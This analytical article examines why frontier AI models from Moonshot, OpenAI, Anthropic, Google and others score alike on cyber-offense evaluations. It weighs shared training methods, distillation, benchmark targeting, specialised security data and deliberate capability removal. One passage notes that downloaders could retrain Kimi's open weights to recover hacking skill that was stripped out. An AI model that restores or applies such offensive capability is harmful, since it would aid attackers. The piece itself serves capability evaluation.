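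General coding scores also predict some cyber results poorly. Moonshot reports that its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet K3.1 Pro failed every run on Zero Energy, while Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

Moonshot's comparison may overstate Kimi's relative performance, since Moonshot ran Kimi at maximum effort and took some competitors' scores from other sources. Terminal-Bench may also not measure the abilities that mattered on Zero Energy, such as forming and testing hypotheses over many hours. Even so, general coding ability alone can't easily explain a gap that large.

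### Similar methods and computing power

Developers may also reach similar performance because they use similar methods at a similar scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all train very large models on text and code, then use reinforcement learning on practical tasks. Moonshot describes the same general approach for K3.1 Pro, applied across hundreds of fields at once.

The close link between release date and general ability fits this explanation, but it does not show which shared cause matters, because newer models tend to have more computing power, better data and better methods together. Zhu had training compute figures for only 58 configurations. Among these, accounting for both compute and release date did not reduce the dominance of the first factor any further than accounting for release date alone.

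Meta is one of the world's richest companies and could pay for computing on the same scale as its rivals, but its model, Muse Wonder, scored 21 points below Fable 5.2. Money and a broadly similar method are evidently not enough to match Fable 5.2. Data, skilled staff and many small technical decisions may also matter, but outsiders can observe very little of these.

The White House has accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that American export controls forbid it to have. If that is true, Moonshot's computing power may have been closer to its American rivals' than one would expect under those controls.

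### Training on other models' outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can let a developer copy some of a leading model's skill without repeating all the work. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

The Decoder suggests that training on Claude's answers could explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with hacking, so those answers would contain a lot of programming and very little exploit writing. A model trained on them might do well on general benchmarks and badly on exploits. In the tests by AISI and CAISI, K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of 41 browser flaws.

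That fits the accusation, but it would also fit a company that had copied nothing and done too little practical training. K3.1 Pro's results somewhat favour the second explanation. Its exploit score on Moonshot's test rose by 48 points in about three months, even though Moonshot had removed security material. More training on Moonshot's own tasks, which the company says it did, would explain the rise. Copying more of the answers Claude blocks would not, because there would be few to copy.

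Distillation is a poor explanation for why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 perform similarly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and GPT-5.5 came out in the same month, so OpenAI had little opportunity to train on Mythos Preview's outputs. Distillation can at most help explain how followers match a leader some months later.

### Benchmarks as shared targets

Developers publish long tables of scores on the same well-known benchmarks, so they all have a reason to improve the same skills. Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why scores rise together, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it helps with everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so every developer pays to improve each one.

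Epoch AI took the Claude profile as slight evidence for the contingent account, because Anthropic's focus on coding and practical tasks had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Moonshot's experiment is evidence for the other account, because general training raised exploit skill without the security material.

If rival models were level only on the tests their developers aim at, their scores should diverge on tests the developers have never seen. The evidence is mixed. Surge AI kept 67 of its 70 spreadsheet tasks private, and the best model scored twice the median there. But Google's and Anthropic's models tied on MKA, whose 200 tasks are also private. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spring models had similar results on The Last Ones, which no developer could have practised on directly. Aiming at the same public benchmarks may have made rival models look more alike on them, but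 it cannot explain all of the similarity.

### Specialised training and stronger unreleased models

A developer can also train a model specifically for security. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which Microsoft built on decades of its own security data. Microsoft reports that its system scores 96% on CyberGym, higher than comparable systems from Google and OpenAI. But the system sends the hardest tenth of its cases to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the score may not be due to the smaller model alone.

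Specialised training could also explain why GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy but came last on MKA. Alternatively, Astra may be better at long technical work and worse at reading images. AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so an obvious test of both explanations is missing.

Public comparisons also leave out models that developers have not released. Anthropic would have looked much weaker on Irregular's test of long attacks if Opus 4.8 had been scored but the restricted Mythos Preview had not. Any developer with an unreleased model could likewise look weaker today than it is.

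A restricted model may be better because it is larger, but a model can also improve a lot without getting larger. K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3, and more post-training raised the score on Moonshot's exploit test from 33.3% to 81%. A restricted model's larger size is therefore weak evidence of how well it can hack.

### Deliberate weakening

Moonshot's removal of security material is the clearest case of a developer reducing a skill on purpose. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want a freely downloadable model to push hacking ability beyond what the best existing models could already do. Moonshot may also have had other reasons, since a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that help find vulnerabilities.

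The reduction was modest. After the removal, the model solved 81% of tasks, down from 90.5%, although its failure rate doubled. Allowing three attempts may also make the loss look smaller than it is. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. This is only a rough guide, because real tasks differ in difficulty.

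Removing the security material did change K3.1 Pro's place among open models. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored about five points lower than that, but would have scored about five points higher with the security material.

K3.1 Pro still did as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, so the weakening did not stop it from attacking networks with basic defences. Someone who downloads the weights could train the model on security tasks and might recover much of what Moonshot removed. A low exploit score for an open model may therefore reflect what its developer chose to release, and understate what an attacker could get from it with some further training.

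### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Moonshot's experiment would be more informative if AISI or CAISI ran it. Moonshot could lend them the version trained with security material, and they could test both versions on ExploitBench and Zero Energy. If the two did almost equally well on every task, general training would be the main source of hacking skill. If only the version trained with security material could exploit a modern browser or break into the hardened network, specialised data would matter most for the hardest work. Closed developers could run the same comparison without releasing either version.

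Another test would be to run Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 on Zero Energy with the same setup that AISI used for Astra. Both did better than Astra on MKA. If they also broke into the network, the by-product explanation would become more plausible. Repeated failures with large budgets would point to something specific in OpenAI's training.

An evaluator could test the distillation explanation by looking for the same gaps in several subjects. If Kimi K3 learned mainly from Claude, it should be unusually weak on topics where Anthropic's classifiers block answers, both in hacking and in other sensitive fields, and closer to Claude on neighbouring topics that the classifiers allow. Anthropic's records of who sent which requests would be more direct evidence, especially if the dates matched Moonshot's training.

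Epoch AI has suggested distinguishing deep from contingent progress by testing models on something unusual that has not leaked into their training and seeing whether the scores follow general ability. It notes that outsiders cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a model because they do not know what it saw in training. Developers could tell an evaluator in confidence what each model saw in training, how large it is, and how much of its training concerned security.
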